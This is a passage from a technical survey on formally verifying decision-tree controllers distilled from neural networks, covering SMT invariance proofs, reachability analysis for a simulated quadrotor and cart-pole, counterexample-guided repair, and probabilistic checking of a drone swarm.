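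How wide must the band be for stronger wind? Let the wind be at most W in either direction, with W above zero, and let the band run from −h to h. If h is below 0.2, the top of the band lies in the middle leaf, where the tree commands nothing and an upward gust carries the drone out. So h must be at least 0.2, and two conditions remain:

- In the middle leaf, the drone can go from v = 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.1W, so h must be at least 0.2 + 0.1W.
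- In the upper leaf, the drone can go from v = h to h − 0.2 + 0.1W. This is no greater than h exactly when W ≤ 2.

The lower leaf gives the same conditions by symmetry. For any W up to 2, the smallest band of this form therefore has half-width

h = 0.2 + 0.1W

which is 0.25 for W = 0.5, 0.3 for W = 1 and 0.4 for W = 2. The inequalities remain linear if W is itself a variable, so a solver can prove the whole family of bands with one query.

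Once W exceeds 2, no bounded interval is invariant. The available thrust limits the downward command to −2, so a steady upward gust of strength W raises the climb rate by at least 0.1(W − 2) every period, whatever the tree does. A drone at the top of any proposed interval therefore leaves it immediately. With W = 2.5, the climb rate can grow by half a metre per second every second indefinitely. Imitation errors and model errors that act like extra acceleration count toward the same limit of 2.

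### Toy Pong: a counterexample and two repairs

Bastani and colleagues applied this encoding to the simplified Pong game whose tree had played perfectly in tests. The game's state is five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The ball travels in a straight line until a bounce reverses one component of its velocity, so the dynamics are exactly piecewise-linear.

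Bastani and colleagues reduced never losing, a property over unlimited time, to a property over a finite number of steps. The screen is 20 units high, and they assumed that the ball always moves at least one unit vertically per step, so it needs at most 40 steps to travel down the screen and back. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies from its new position, and the paddle never misses. This is an invariance argument that covers up to 40 steps at a time instead of one.

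The tree had 31 nodes. Z3, an SMT solver, found the counterexample near the edge of the screen, where the paddle can oscillate and miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues studied the case by hand and found two repairs. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree's original action was bad. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, and each check took just under five seconds.

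Of the two repairs, only the extra test corrects the controller. The longer paddle makes the task easier, which on an aircraft might mean fitting stronger motors or accepting a wider corridor. Reading a counterexample and editing the tree by hand is practical for a tree with 31 nodes but probably not for one with thousands. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) automates such repairs for controllers with one fixed action per region.

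### Cart and pole: ten steps of a linear model

The second correctness proof concerns a cart that moves to the right while keeping a pole upright. The tree has one test and two leaves, which set the force on the cart to +1 or −1. All four state variables (the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole) start between −0.05 and 0.05. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole never leans beyond a set limit, but only after two simplifications.

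The first was to replace unlimited time with ten steps, or a fifth of a second at the usual control period of 0.02 seconds. A tree with two leaves allows only 1,024 sequences of actions over ten steps, which partly explains the speed. König and colleagues later showed that a ten-step proof is weak evidence about longer runs. The six trees they could not verify for 200 steps all passed a ten-step check, and two of them failed before step 200 from some starting states.

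Because a real pole's equations of motion contain sines and cosines of its angle, Bastani and colleagues also simplified the dynamics to a linear approximation that is accurate for small angles. They did not bound the approximation error, so the proof applies to the linear model and does not strictly cover the nonlinear one. They suggest enclosing the true dynamics between upper and lower piecewise-linear bounds. A proof that allowed any next state between these bounds would also hold for the nonlinear equations.

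A quadrotor needs the same treatment because the upward part of its thrust is the total thrust times the cosine of its tilt. Both quantities change, so their product is not linear in either the state or the command. The climb-rate example avoids this only because its drone never tilts.

### Stability with a different teacher

Bastani and colleagues began their stability proof with the ordinary balancing task, in which the cart does not have to travel. Both the network and the tree that imitated it scored a perfect 200, but neither was stable. The score depends on keeping the pole up, not on bringing it to rest. Both controllers could only apply a force of +1 or −1, so neither could apply zero force and let an upright pole stand still.

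They therefore replaced the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that repeatedly approximates the dynamics by a linear model and calculates the best command for it. They distilled this regulator into the three-node tree with linear leaves described earlier, so the stability proof is about a surrogate of a classical controller. It does not show that a tree distilled from a neural network can be stable.

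Near the target, the tree applies the linear formula of a single leaf, so the proof needs only that formula and the dynamics. Bastani and colleagues looked for a Lyapunov function V(s) = sᵀPs, a quadratic expression in the four state variables that plays the role of e² in the height-holding example. They first chose the matrix P so that V decreases under a linear approximation of the dynamics. Then they used a more accurate approximation, the degree-5 Taylor polynomial, and computed the largest ρ for which V still decreases at every state with V(s) ≤ ρ except the target itself.

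The second step requires an inequality between polynomials to hold at infinitely many states, which a solver for linear formulas cannot check. Bastani and colleagues used sum-of-squares optimisation instead. If the program can write a polynomial as a sum of squares, that polynomial is never negative, so the inequality holds everywhere. The calculation took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75. According to the paper, this guarantees that the pole settles from every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of the target, or about 1.7 degrees for the angle. An exhaustive search over small cells, which the researchers believed to be the only method then available for networks, ran for more than ten minutes and covered a region with 10⁻¹⁵ times the volume.

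The proof ignores the error of the Taylor approximation, which is small near the target but not zero. It also covers only the leaf's formula, not the whole tree. The paper takes the set where V(s) ≤ ρ and keeps the part inside the leaf region, but a pole that starts there can swing across the leaf's boundary on its way to rest, and the tree then applies a different formula. To close this gap, ρ has to be small enough for the whole set to fit inside the leaf region, and the paper does not report checking this.

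### Local robustness as a linear program

Bastani and colleagues also calculated how far a measurement can be wrong before the tree changes its action. Let s₀ be the true state. For every leaf that holds a different action, they solve a linear program, which finds the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints:

minimise ε
subject to: s passes every test on the path to that leaf, and |sᵢ − s₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every variable i

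The result is the distance from s₀ to the nearest state in that leaf region, measured by the variable that has to change most. The tree's margin at s₀ is the smallest of these distances over all such leaves. In the climb-rate tree at v = 0.05, the descending leaf is 0.15 away and the climbing leaf 0.25, so the margin is 0.15. If every test uses a single variable, the leaf regions are boxes, each distance takes a few subtractions, and the total work grows linearly with the number of leaves.

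For Atari Pong, this calculation took under three seconds on the tree, while Reluplex took from 12 seconds to over an hour on a network. The tree's margins at the five states ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 and were accurate to 0.00001, whereas Reluplex located the network's margins only to within 0.1. The tree's teacher worked from screen images, so Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network for this test on the seven numbers that the tree uses. The timings therefore compare two kinds of policy for the same game and do not establish how robust the teacher is.

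### Polytopic trees: mapping the safe region

A yes-or-no verdict on a set of starting states has limited use when only some of them are safe, because one unsafe state fails the whole set. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani, in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers* (2019), instead compute which states are safe and which are unsafe. A state is safe if the closed loop reaches a goal set from it without leaving the permitted states, and unsafe if the closed loop leaves them. A polytopic tree, which records the proof and is not a decision tree, is a network of polytopes (bounded regions with flat sides) in which each leads to the next.

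The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a random state that is not yet classified.
2. Simulate the closed loop from there until it reaches a region already known to be safe or unsafe.
3. Record which linear formula applied at each step.
4. Use a linear program to find a polytope of starting states around the simulated path that go through the same formulas and end in the same known region.
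5. Add that polytope, and the ones it passes through, to the safe or unsafe set.

With the climb-rate tree, one simulation can classify many states. Suppose there is no wind and the goal is a climb rate between −0.2 and 0.2. From v = 0.5, the climb rate falls to 0.3 and then to 0.1, using the descending leaf twice. Any other starting rate v uses the same leaves if v > 0.2 and v − 0.2 > 0.2, and then reaches the goal if v − 0.4 is between −0.2 and 0.2. All three conditions hold for 0.4 < v ≤ 0.6, so this whole interval is safe.

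Each linear program is small, and its size grows quadratically with the number of state variables and linearly with the length of the path. Sadraddini and colleagues prove that every classification the algorithm makes is correct. They also prove, under mild assumptions about the sampling, that given enough time it will classify almost every state that is either safe or unsafe. States that are neither, for example because the closed loop cycles forever outside the goal, remain unclassified.

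Their test system was a simulated pendulum balanced upright next to a springy wall, modeled with one linear formula for free motion and another for contact. They used VIPER to distill trees of several depths from a network and mapped the safe region of each. The trees handled contact well because a constant command is enough there. The trees did badly when the pendulum leaned away from the wall and moved slowly, because constant commands could not steer it into the goal. These maps are more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample because they show where a tree needs linear leaves or where another controller should take over.

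The network used to train the trees was too large for the method. At every step, a polytope has to fit inside a region where the network's units keep a single on-off pattern, and those regions can be very small. Sadraddini and colleagues therefore trained much smaller networks separately, but these controlled the pendulum poorly. In some of them, a thin strip of unsafe states ran through a large safe region, a fault that random tests can easily miss.

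The method's main restriction for flight is that it assumes deterministic dynamics. A gust can push the aircraft out of the recorded sequence of formulas, and the published algorithm has no term for disturbances, which it would need for its safe region to be valid outdoors.

### Ensembles of trees

A single tree may be too coarse to imitate a complicated network. One remedy is an ensemble, which sums the outputs of many trees. If each tree scores every action, the ensemble chooses the action with the highest total. The policy is still piecewise-constant, but each of its regions is the overlap of one leaf region from every tree. Ten trees with 16 leaves each have up to 16¹⁰ combinations of leaves, or about a trillion, though most of the overlaps are empty.

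*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool that checks properties of tree ensembles without listing every combination of leaves from the different trees. VoTE first bounds the ensemble's output over a whole set of inputs. If the bounds show whether the property holds, it stops. Otherwise, it splits the set along the leaf regions of one tree and tries again on each part. The tool was practical for up to 25 trees with depths of up to 20 when there were few input variables.

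Collision avoidance is the only flight application. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) extends VoTE and applies it to an ensemble for aircraft collision avoidance. VoTE checks only input-output rules, so a successful check does not show that aircraft following the ensemble's advice stay apart.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) verifies tree ensembles in closed loop. The method groups states by which of a few statements, called predicates, are true of them. For the climb-rate drone, the predicates "v < −0.25" and "v > 0.25" divide the states into those below, inside and above the band. For each pair of groups, a solver checks whether the policy can move the system from some state in one to some state in the other. It finds no move out of the middle group, so a drone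 that starts there never leaves.

If the groups are too coarse, the map may contain a path to an unsafe state even though no real run follows that path. The method then adds predicates to rule out the path and checks the new map. It repeats this until the map has no unsafe path, which proves safety, or until it finds a real violation. Engineers therefore don't have to guess the invariant set, but the method can run out of time or memory before it reaches a result.

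The solver for the individual moves is Veritas, introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). It solves an optimisation problem, searching for the largest margin by which a given action's score can exceed the scores of all the others in a region. It maintains an upper and a lower bound on this margin, so an unfinished search still gives some information. If the upper bound falls below zero, the ensemble never chooses that action in the region.

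Veritas accepts only box-shaped constraints, but the dynamics link several variables, as in v′ = v + 0.1(u + w). Jain and colleagues express such links as extra trees that subtract a large penalty from the action's score whenever the link does not hold, so any solution that Veritas finds must satisfy the dynamics. The number of extra trees can grow exponentially with the number of variables in one constraint. This growth was manageable in their benchmarks but could become a serious obstacle for a quadrotor, where motions along and around the axes affect one another.

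The benchmarks were two planning puzzles, a logistics task and a simulated ground robot called Turtlebot. The logistics task is named Beluga after the Airbus transport plane, but it concerns the storage of aircraft parts on racks. Jain and colleagues distilled neural networks into ensembles of 5 to 30 trees and limited each check to 12 hours. Except on the smallest puzzles, Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 and Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser. The ensembles were usually much faster to verify than the original networks. In several cases the method proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, while the check of its network ran out of time. On most tasks, the ensembles' fidelity to the networks was near 100%. But 30 trees are harder to read than one, so some interpretability is lost.

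The Turtlebot must avoid obstacles, and its distance readings change nonlinearly as it moves. Jain and colleagues replaced each exact change with a range of outcomes that includes it, so a proof of safety for the simplified model also holds for the original. One of the two teacher networks could drive the robot into a wall, but the ensembles distilled from it were provably safe because they turned at the last step instead of driving forward. Jain and colleagues had selected these ensembles for the highest fidelity on 10,000 sampled states, and they attribute the difference in safety to chance. Relying on the ensembles' proof to deploy the network would therefore have put an unsafe controller on the robot.

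## Computing every reachable state, from a quadrotor model to policy repair

The SMT proofs above need linear formulas for the next state, and they check the system only at the instants when the controller acts. Set-based reachability analysis avoids both limits. It takes the set of all allowed starting states, moves it forward in time under the tree's commands, and records every state it reaches along the way.

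The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can reach from the allowed initial states. Programs can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some others. If the over-approximation contains no forbidden states, no run of the model reaches one. If it does contain forbidden states, the check is inconclusive, because the model may never reach them.

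### Violations between two control instants

Suppose a drone is 20 centimetres below a ceiling and climbing at 1 metre per second. Its controller commands a downward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and holds that command for a one-second control period. After t seconds the drone is t − t² metres above its starting height. It is back at that height when the period ends, but halfway through it would have been 25 centimetres up, 5 centimetres past the ceiling. Checking only the two control instants would miss this violation.

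A safety margin can close this gap if the acceleration has a known limit. Let a be the largest acceleration in either direction and T the control period. Between two control instants, the drone can rise above the higher of its two sampled heights by at most aT²/8. With a = 2 m/s², that is 25 centimetres for a period of one second, 1 centimetre for 0.2 seconds and a tenth of a millimetre for 0.02 seconds. The gap therefore matters most for controllers with long control periods.

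The second problem is that nonlinear dynamics usually have no exact formula for the state at the next control instant. Engineers use an approximate formula instead, and its error can leave a gap in the proof, as it did in the ten-step check of the cart and pole. Schilling and colleagues address both problems with what they describe as the first algorithm to verify decision-tree policies directly in continuous time.

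### Splitting the set and moving each part

The algorithm keeps a queue of sets, each labelled with the time at which it begins. For every set in the queue, it works through one control period:

1. It sends the set down the tree. If the whole set lies on one side of a node's threshold, the algorithm follows that branch. Otherwise it cuts the set at the threshold and follows both branches.
2. For each piece that arrives at a leaf, it holds the leaf's action fixed. It then encloses all the states that the piece passes through during the period, and separately the states in which the piece ends.
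3. It adds the states passed through to a record of reachable states, and it puts the end states in the queue for the next period.

The algorithm stops when every set has reached the time limit. The reach-avoid property holds if no recorded set intersects the forbidden set and every final set lies inside the goal.

Schilling and colleagues enclose the motion in step 2 with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an interval that provably contains the polynomial's error. For example, x − x³/6 ± 0.0003 is a Taylor model of sin x for x between −0.5 and 0.5. In step 2, the polynomial's variables are the starting state and the time since the period began. The Taylor model's values over the whole period enclose the states passed through, and its values at the end enclose the end states. Bastani and colleagues' stability proof also used a Taylor polynomial but ignored its error,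 whereas a Taylor model includes the error in every later calculation.

Step 1 takes little computation because each test in these trees uses a single variable, so the smallest box around a set shows whether the set crosses a threshold. If it does, the program replaces the set with that box and cuts the box at the threshold, because cutting a curved set exactly is hard.

Most of the surplus states come from this replacement. A box records the range of each variable but loses the relationships between variables, for example that only the highest drones are still climbing. The surplus grows from one period to the next, which specialists call the wrapping effect. If the dynamics turn a square of states by 45 degrees each period, much as an oscillation turns position into velocity and back, the true set after eight periods is the original square again. But the box around a square turned by 45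 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square, so a program that draws a new box every period ends with one 16 times as wide as the original square.

The algorithm avoids some of this loss. It does not cut a set if all the leaves the set reaches hold the same action, and it follows only the branches that the set enters. The published tests would have failed without these savings. When Schilling and colleagues gave their systems to a general-purpose reachability tool, it got stuck at the first cut each time. For a cart and pole, the tool handled four of 25 control periods in 22 seconds and then failed in the fifth.

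*Verification of AI-controlled systems* (Schilling, 2023) contrasts the difficulties that trees and networks cause. A network can output infinitely many commands, but its command usually changes gradually with the state, so nearby states tend to stay together. A tree has finitely many commands, but it can give opposite commands to two almost identical states on either side of a threshold. The set of reachable states then breaks into pieces that move apart. This partly offsets the advantage trees have when a program checks only a single action.

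### From a time limit to unlimited time

To extend a time-limited result to unlimited time, Schilling and colleagues look for a fixpoint, where a further period produces no new states.

The height-holding drone from the first section shows how this works. It has a three-leaf tree with thresholds at ±0.5 metres, a half-second control period and gusts that shift it by at most 0.1 metres per period. Suppose its height error starts between 0.3 and 1.2 metres:

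- In period 1, the threshold at 0.5 cuts the interval. Below the threshold the drone holds still and ends between 0.2 and 0.6. Above it the drone descends and ends between −0.1 and 0.8. Together, the end states run from −0.1 to 0.8.
- In period 2, the same steps give an interval from −0.2 to 0.6.
- In periods 3 to 6, wind lowers the bottom of the interval by 0.1 each time, until the interval runs from −0.6 to 0.6.
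- In period 7, the lowest states are below −0.5 and the tree makes the drone climb. The interval stays at −0.6 to 0.6.

Period 7 adds no new states, so the error at the control instants always stays between −0.6 and 1.2. From period 6 onwards it stays within ±0.6, the band we proved invariant in the first section. Computing the reachable states gives this band directly, so we don't have to propose it first as we did there.

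The test is valid only if the program compares sets at the start of a control period, because in the middle of a period the same state can be moving under different commands. The program must also compute where the surplus states in its over-approximations lead. If it added them to the record without doing so, a later set could fall inside the record and still contain states whose future it never computed. The algorithm avoids this by always continuing from the enlarged sets. The program runs the test only just after a cut, when the sets are boxes and easy to compare.

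Schilling and colleagues proved that a five-node tree keeps a pole upright on a simulated cart for unlimited time. The tree pushes left if the pole leans left by more than 0.014 or rotates left faster than 0.201, and otherwise pushes right. From starting angles of up to 0.05, the pole never leans beyond 0.06. The main text gives this limit in degrees, but the unit must be radians, which makes the limit about 3.4 degrees. The proof uses the full nonlinear equations, so it is much stronger than the earlier ten-step proof for a linear model.

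However, the program found the fixpoint only for the pole's angle and angular velocity. This is enough to prove that the pole stays up, because neither the tree's choice nor the pole's motion depends on the cart's position. But the proof does not bound how far the cart travels. A comparable proof for a drone would show that it stays level forever, but would not rule out its drifting into a wall.

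The other test systems had narrower starting sets or shorter time limits. For an acrobot, a two-link arm that swings its free end up to a target height, the proofs cover starting angles within intervals a thousandth of a radian wide. In Mountain Car, which the researchers modelled in discrete time, the car reaches the top within 132 steps from starting positions between −0.505 and −0.445. Schilling and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the cart must swing up a pole that starts hanging down, but could not verify it.

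### The quadrotor study

The flight example is a simulated quadrotor that has to follow a planned path, stay inside a safety corridor around it and reach a goal region. The state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. The action sets the pitch θ, the roll φ and the thrust acceleration α. With g for gravity, the three components of velocity change at the rates

v̇x = g·tan θ,  v̇y = −g·tan φ,  v̇z = α − g

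and position changes at the rate given by velocity. The equations contain no disturbance term, so the model has no wind. They also let the drone take on any commanded tilt and thrust instantly, although a real one has to rotate first and its motors need time to change speed. The proof therefore concerns an outer-loop controller and assumes a perfect attitude controller beneath it.

The quadrotor model is simpler than it looks because the tree chooses among eight fixed actions, and all three accelerations are constant while the drone holds one of them. The tangents only convert the fixed tilts into these accelerations. The drone's motion is therefore an exact quadratic function of time, and its state at the next control instant depends linearly on its current state. As a result, the sampled version of this problem would also suit an SMT solver, and the study is a weaker test of nonlinear dynamics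 than the acrobot.

In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) set the original task and trained the teacher network to approximate a model predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the drone. The network has two hidden layers of 20 tanh units. Each of its eight actions combines one of two pitches, one of two rolls and one of two thrusts. Pitch and roll are each ±0.1 radians, or about 5.7 degrees, and the thrust acceleration is either 7.81 or 11.81 metres per second squared. The drone therefore always accelerates at about 1 metre per second squared along each horizontal axis and 2 vertically. No action makes it hover, so it has to switch between actions constantly to stay near its path.

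Schilling and colleagues collected 500 state-action pairs from this network and fitted a tree by plain imitation, without the extra rounds of DAgger or VIPER. The tree has 177 nodes and depth 10. A binary tree of that size has 89 leaves, so each leaf had fewer than six samples on average. They report no fidelity figure for the tree.

All flights start within 5 centimetres of the origin along each horizontal axis, with every other variable at zero. The controller acts every 0.2 seconds for 30 periods, so each flight lasts six seconds. In Ivanov and colleagues' model (the Verisig study), the planned position moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second along each axis, so it travels at most 1.5 metres per axis during a flight. At these accelerations, the drone can stray between control instants only about a centimetre beyond its sampled positions.

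The algorithm proved that the tree keeps the drone inside the corridor and brings it to the goal from every allowed start. The proof covers only a limited time span, because the system's timed plan makes it change with time, and the fixpoint test does not apply to such systems.

### Comparison with the proof of the network

Ivanov and colleagues had already verified the teacher network itself on this task. Their method relies on the fact that a tanh unit solves a simple differential equation:

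d tanh(x)/dx = 1 − tanh²(x)

It can therefore rewrite each layer of the network as a set of differential equations and combine them with the drone's equations. Flow*, a standard reachability tool, then uses Taylor models to enclose the behaviour of the whole system. The proof shows that the drone stays within 0.32 metres of its plan along every axis, which is close enough to avoid the obstacles.

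Verifying the whole set of starting positions at once would have made the approximation errors too large, so the researchers divided it into 16 squares, each 2.5 centimetres across, and verified them separately. Each run took between 647 and 3,534 seconds, and together they took about seven and a half hours. The researchers attribute the long times to the network's eight separate actions, because the tool had to follow every possible sequence of actions from each square. The tree also has eight actions, but its verifier handled all starting positions together.

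The results table in Schilling and colleagues gives the time for the tree as 84 seconds, averaged over ten runs, and the text gives 6.5 minutes. The same disagreement appears for two of the other systems:

| Simulated system | Tree nodes | Time in the results table | Time in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 84 s | 6.5 min |
| Cart and pole | 5 | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, smaller tree | 7 | 101 s | 100 s |
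| Acrobot, larger tree | 9 | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain Car | 9 | 7 s | 16 s |

Neither the paper nor the published code explains the difference. According to Schilling and colleagues' instructions for the code, the script runs each verification twice because the programming language Julia compiles a program during its first run. The longer times might include compilation, but then the acrobot times should differ too, and they are nearly identical. The text may instead contain times from an earlier version of the experiment. Schilling's talk repeats the figure of 84 seconds for the quadrotor.

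Even at 6.5 minutes, verifying the tree on a laptop took about a seventieth of the network's total time. Some of that gain may come from newer software and hardware, since the studies are five years apart and used different reachability tools. The comparison also covers only one task and a network with 40 hidden units. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that a surrogate tree can be easier to verify in closed loop than its teacher. The two proofs are independent, so the result for the tree did not establish that the network was safe.

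### Why no algorithm works for every tree

The difficulty of closed-loop verification does not come only from complicated aircraft dynamics. Schilling and colleagues prove this with the simplest dynamics they could choose, in which the action directly sets how fast each state variable changes:

ẋ = u

Their proof that the unlimited-time problem is undecidable works by showing that a tree can run any computer program. It uses a counter machine, which has two counters and a numbered list of instructions and can, despite its simplicity, carry out any computation. Three state variables store the two counters and the number of the current instruction. The upper part of the tree tests the instruction number, and the leaves below carry out the instruction. With a control period of one time unit:

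- Instruction 3, "add one to the first counter", becomes a leaf with the action (1, 0, 1). It raises the first counter by one and moves on to instruction 4.
- Instruction 5, "if the first counter is zero, go to instruction 2", becomes a test with two leaves. If the counter is zero, the action is (0, 0, −3), which changes the instruction number from 5 to 2. Otherwise the action is (0, 0, 1).
- The instruction "stop" becomes a leaf that sets the instruction number to zero, and zero is the goal.

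The system reaches its goal if and only if the program eventually stops. An algorithm that solved every reach-avoid problem could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The construction needs counters that can grow without limit. A drone in a bounded airspace with finite-precision sensors cannot provide them, but it is still true that no verifier can work for every tree and every model.

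With a limit on the number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable amount of time. Modest memory is enough for these simple dynamics because a program can guess a starting state that leads to a violation and simulate the run, storing only the current state and the step count. Schilling and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any in this class by encoding a computer with a fixed amount of memory. Each memory cell has its own state variable, and two more variables record the machine's internal state and its position in memory. Even their smallest example, with a single input symbol, needs a tree with 36 leaves.

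The set-based algorithm can also need far more memory than the problem requires, because it computes the whole reachable set instead of searching for one bad run. In each control period, a set can break into as many pieces as the tree has leaves. With L leaves and k periods, the algorithm may have to follow

L^k sets

For the five-node cart-and-pole tree, which has three leaves, 25 periods could produce about 850 billion sets. For the quadrotor's 89 leaves and 30 periods, the bound is about 3 × 10⁵⁸. The actual number must have been far smaller, since the run finished within minutes. Usually a set lies entirely inside one leaf region, or the leaves it reaches share an action.

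In the experience of Schilling and colleagues, verification time depends mainly on how often a set straddles a threshold, not on the number of nodes, so it is hard to predict from the size of a tree. A controller that switches often near its target, as a drone without a hover command must, can take a long time to verify even if its tree is small. Dividing the starting set into smaller pieces can help, because a smaller piece is more likely to fall entirely on one side of a threshold.

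### Boxes and zonotopes

VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, also propagates sets through a tree, but in discrete time. It can represent the sets as boxes or as zonotopes. A zonotope is a flat-sided shape that is symmetric about its centre, such as a parallelogram or a regular hexagon, and a program stores it as a centre plus a list of directions and lengths.

Boxes suit the tree because cutting a box at a threshold on one variable splits it into two smaller boxes without error. But moving a box through the dynamics usually tilts or bends it, so the program has to enclose the result in a larger box. Zonotopes handle the dynamics better, since a linear step turns a zonotope into another zonotope without error. In the earlier example with the turning square, a zonotope would return to exactly its original size. But cutting a zonotope usually leaves pieces that are no longer symmetric,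 so the program has to enclose each piece in a new zonotope.

König and colleagues chose boxes for the cart and pole, where the trees change their action often and cuts dominate. They chose zonotopes for a continuous-action version of Mountain Car, because position and velocity depend strongly on each other. They also divided its starting positions into 16,384 small intervals. To limit the number of sets, the verifier drops any set that lies inside another with the same action, which loses no reachable states. It also rounds every calculation outwards so that rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof. The proofs do not cover motion between control instants.

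König and colleagues could verify one cart-and-pole tree for only 27 steps, although its test score was near the maximum. A poorly chosen reward cannot explain this, because the reward measures exactly the property that the verifier checks. The controller earns a point for every step until the pole falls too far or the cart leaves its track. Most of the failed proofs also reflected real failures. The researchers distilled 21 trees with VIPER, including lower-scoring ones, and a search of 100 million starting states found a real failure before step 200 in 20 of them.

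### Retraining a tree from its failed proofs

A failed check produces a counterexample region, a set of states that leads to the violation. Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by studying such a case by hand. VESPA automates the repair in a loop:

1. The verifier follows the reachable sets until one of them violates the property.
2. VESPA traces the violating set back through its recorded actions to an earlier region. At the moment of violation it is too late to recover, so it goes back ten steps for the cart and pole. For Mountain Car it goes back to the start, because an early mistake can prevent the car from ever reaching the top.
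3. Reinforcement learning continues to train the tree. Half of the practice runs begin in the counterexample regions, and half begin from ordinary starting states so that the tree does not forget what it has learned.
4. The verifier checks the new tree. For the cart and pole, the new tree replaces the old one if its proof covers at least as many steps. For Mountain Car, it has to be safe from a larger share of starting positions.

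To isolate the effect of the counterexamples, König and colleagues ran the same loop on the same SYMPOL trees but used only ordinary starting states. In this control, the verifier still accepted or rejected trees.

For the cart and pole, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7 with counterexamples and to at least 85.2 without them. Further training and selection alone therefore achieved about three quarters of the measured gain (21.4 of 28.9 steps). That fraction may understate the value of the counterexamples, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs that used them and in 26 of the 48 that did not, and the average counts only the steps proved before that happened. The early results are clearer, with trees trained on counterexamples reaching an average of 85.1 verified steps after two rounds of training, while the control method needed ten rounds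 to reach that level.

No run produced a proof covering all 200 steps. Three years earlier, Schilling and colleagues had proved a result for a cart and pole over unlimited time, but their tree had only three leaves and their proof did not require the cart to stay on its track. VESPA's trees had depth 7, and its safety limits covered both the pole and the cart. The number of verified steps therefore depends heavily on the tree and the property, as well as on the verifier.

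The repairs also made the cart-and-pole trees worse at their original task. The average score fell from 496 to 423 with counterexamples and to 477 without them. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the retraining runs ended at step 200, while the score counts up to 500 steps. A repaired tree can be provably safe for longer at the start of a run and still fail more often later. Engineers would have to retest the whole flight after each repair to an aircraft's controller.

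In Mountain Car, "safe" means that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps, with no forbidden region to avoid. Before retraining, the verifier could prove this for an average of 55.7% of the starting intervals, and none of the 12 trees passed for all of them. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs with counterexamples produced a tree that was proven safe from every starting position, compared with 46 of 60 without them. The average score rose from 84 to 92 with both methods.

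Over-approximation caused few of the original failures. In a separate check of the unrepaired trees, 98.6% of the intervals without a proof contained a real run that missed the goal. The advantage of the counterexamples is less certain. Both methods succeeded in 42 pairs of runs, only the counterexample method succeeded in 11, and only the control method succeeded in four. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to four would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The runs were also not fully independent, since they came from only six separately trained trees.

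VESPA has not yet repaired a flight controller. Its test systems have two and four state variables, with known equations and no disturbances, and the four-variable system exhausted the memory of a large graphics processor. The quadrotor model of Schilling and colleagues has six variables, and the racing simulator described in the first section has 17. Verifying a full flight model would require either a much more compact way to represent sets of states or a tree whose thresholds the reachable states seldom cross.

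## Probabilistic checking of a simulated drone swarm

The checks described so far test whether any state violates a property, whereas probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a violation is. Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal apply this method in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* to surrogate trees for a team of simulated drones that exchange messages. They report a collision probability of 0.3% per mission, against a limit of 1%. That figure combines exact arithmetic with probabilities estimated from samples. Some of the paper's other numbers conflict with one another.

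### How a checker computes a probability

The checker works on a Markov chain, a set of states with the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace the method to 1980s work on randomised algorithms. Engineers have since used it on airbags, pacemakers and satellites.

Farooq and Iqbal use a model checker called PRISM, in which the collision property reads

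P<=0.01 [ F collide ]

F stands for "eventually". As PRISM's *The P operator* explains, the property is true if the probability of ever reaching a collision is at most 0.01. Writing P=? instead makes PRISM return the probability.

Take two drones that are apart, near each other or in collision, with invented probabilities. If they are apart, they become near in the next step with probability 0.1. If they are near, they collide with probability 0.001, stay near with probability 0.1 and otherwise move apart. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of a collision within k steps from situation s. It is 1 if the drones have already collided. Otherwise p₀(s) is 0, and

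pₖ(s) = sum over all s′ of (probability of moving from s to s′) × pₖ₋₁(s′)

For drones that start apart, the calculated collision probability is 0 after one step, 0.0001 after two and 0.0002 after three. After 200 steps it is about 2%, so the property fails. The calculation needs no simulated runs, but its result depends on the input probabilities. If near drones collided with probability 0.0005 instead, the result would be just under 1% and the property would hold.

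### The task and the trees

The drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and must capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell in one of four directions. It also sends one of 128 possible messages, which reaches drones up to 8 cells away. A mission ends when the team has captured all the targets or after 200 steps. There is no wind and every move succeeds, so the trees act as a planner. A real drone would need a separate controller to fly each move.

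Farooq and Iqbal tested teams of three, five and seven drones, with five as the main case. They fitted one tree per drone with CART, using 100,000 recorded state-action pairs from 1,000 missions. The method is plain imitation, without the extra data collection used in DAgger or VIPER.

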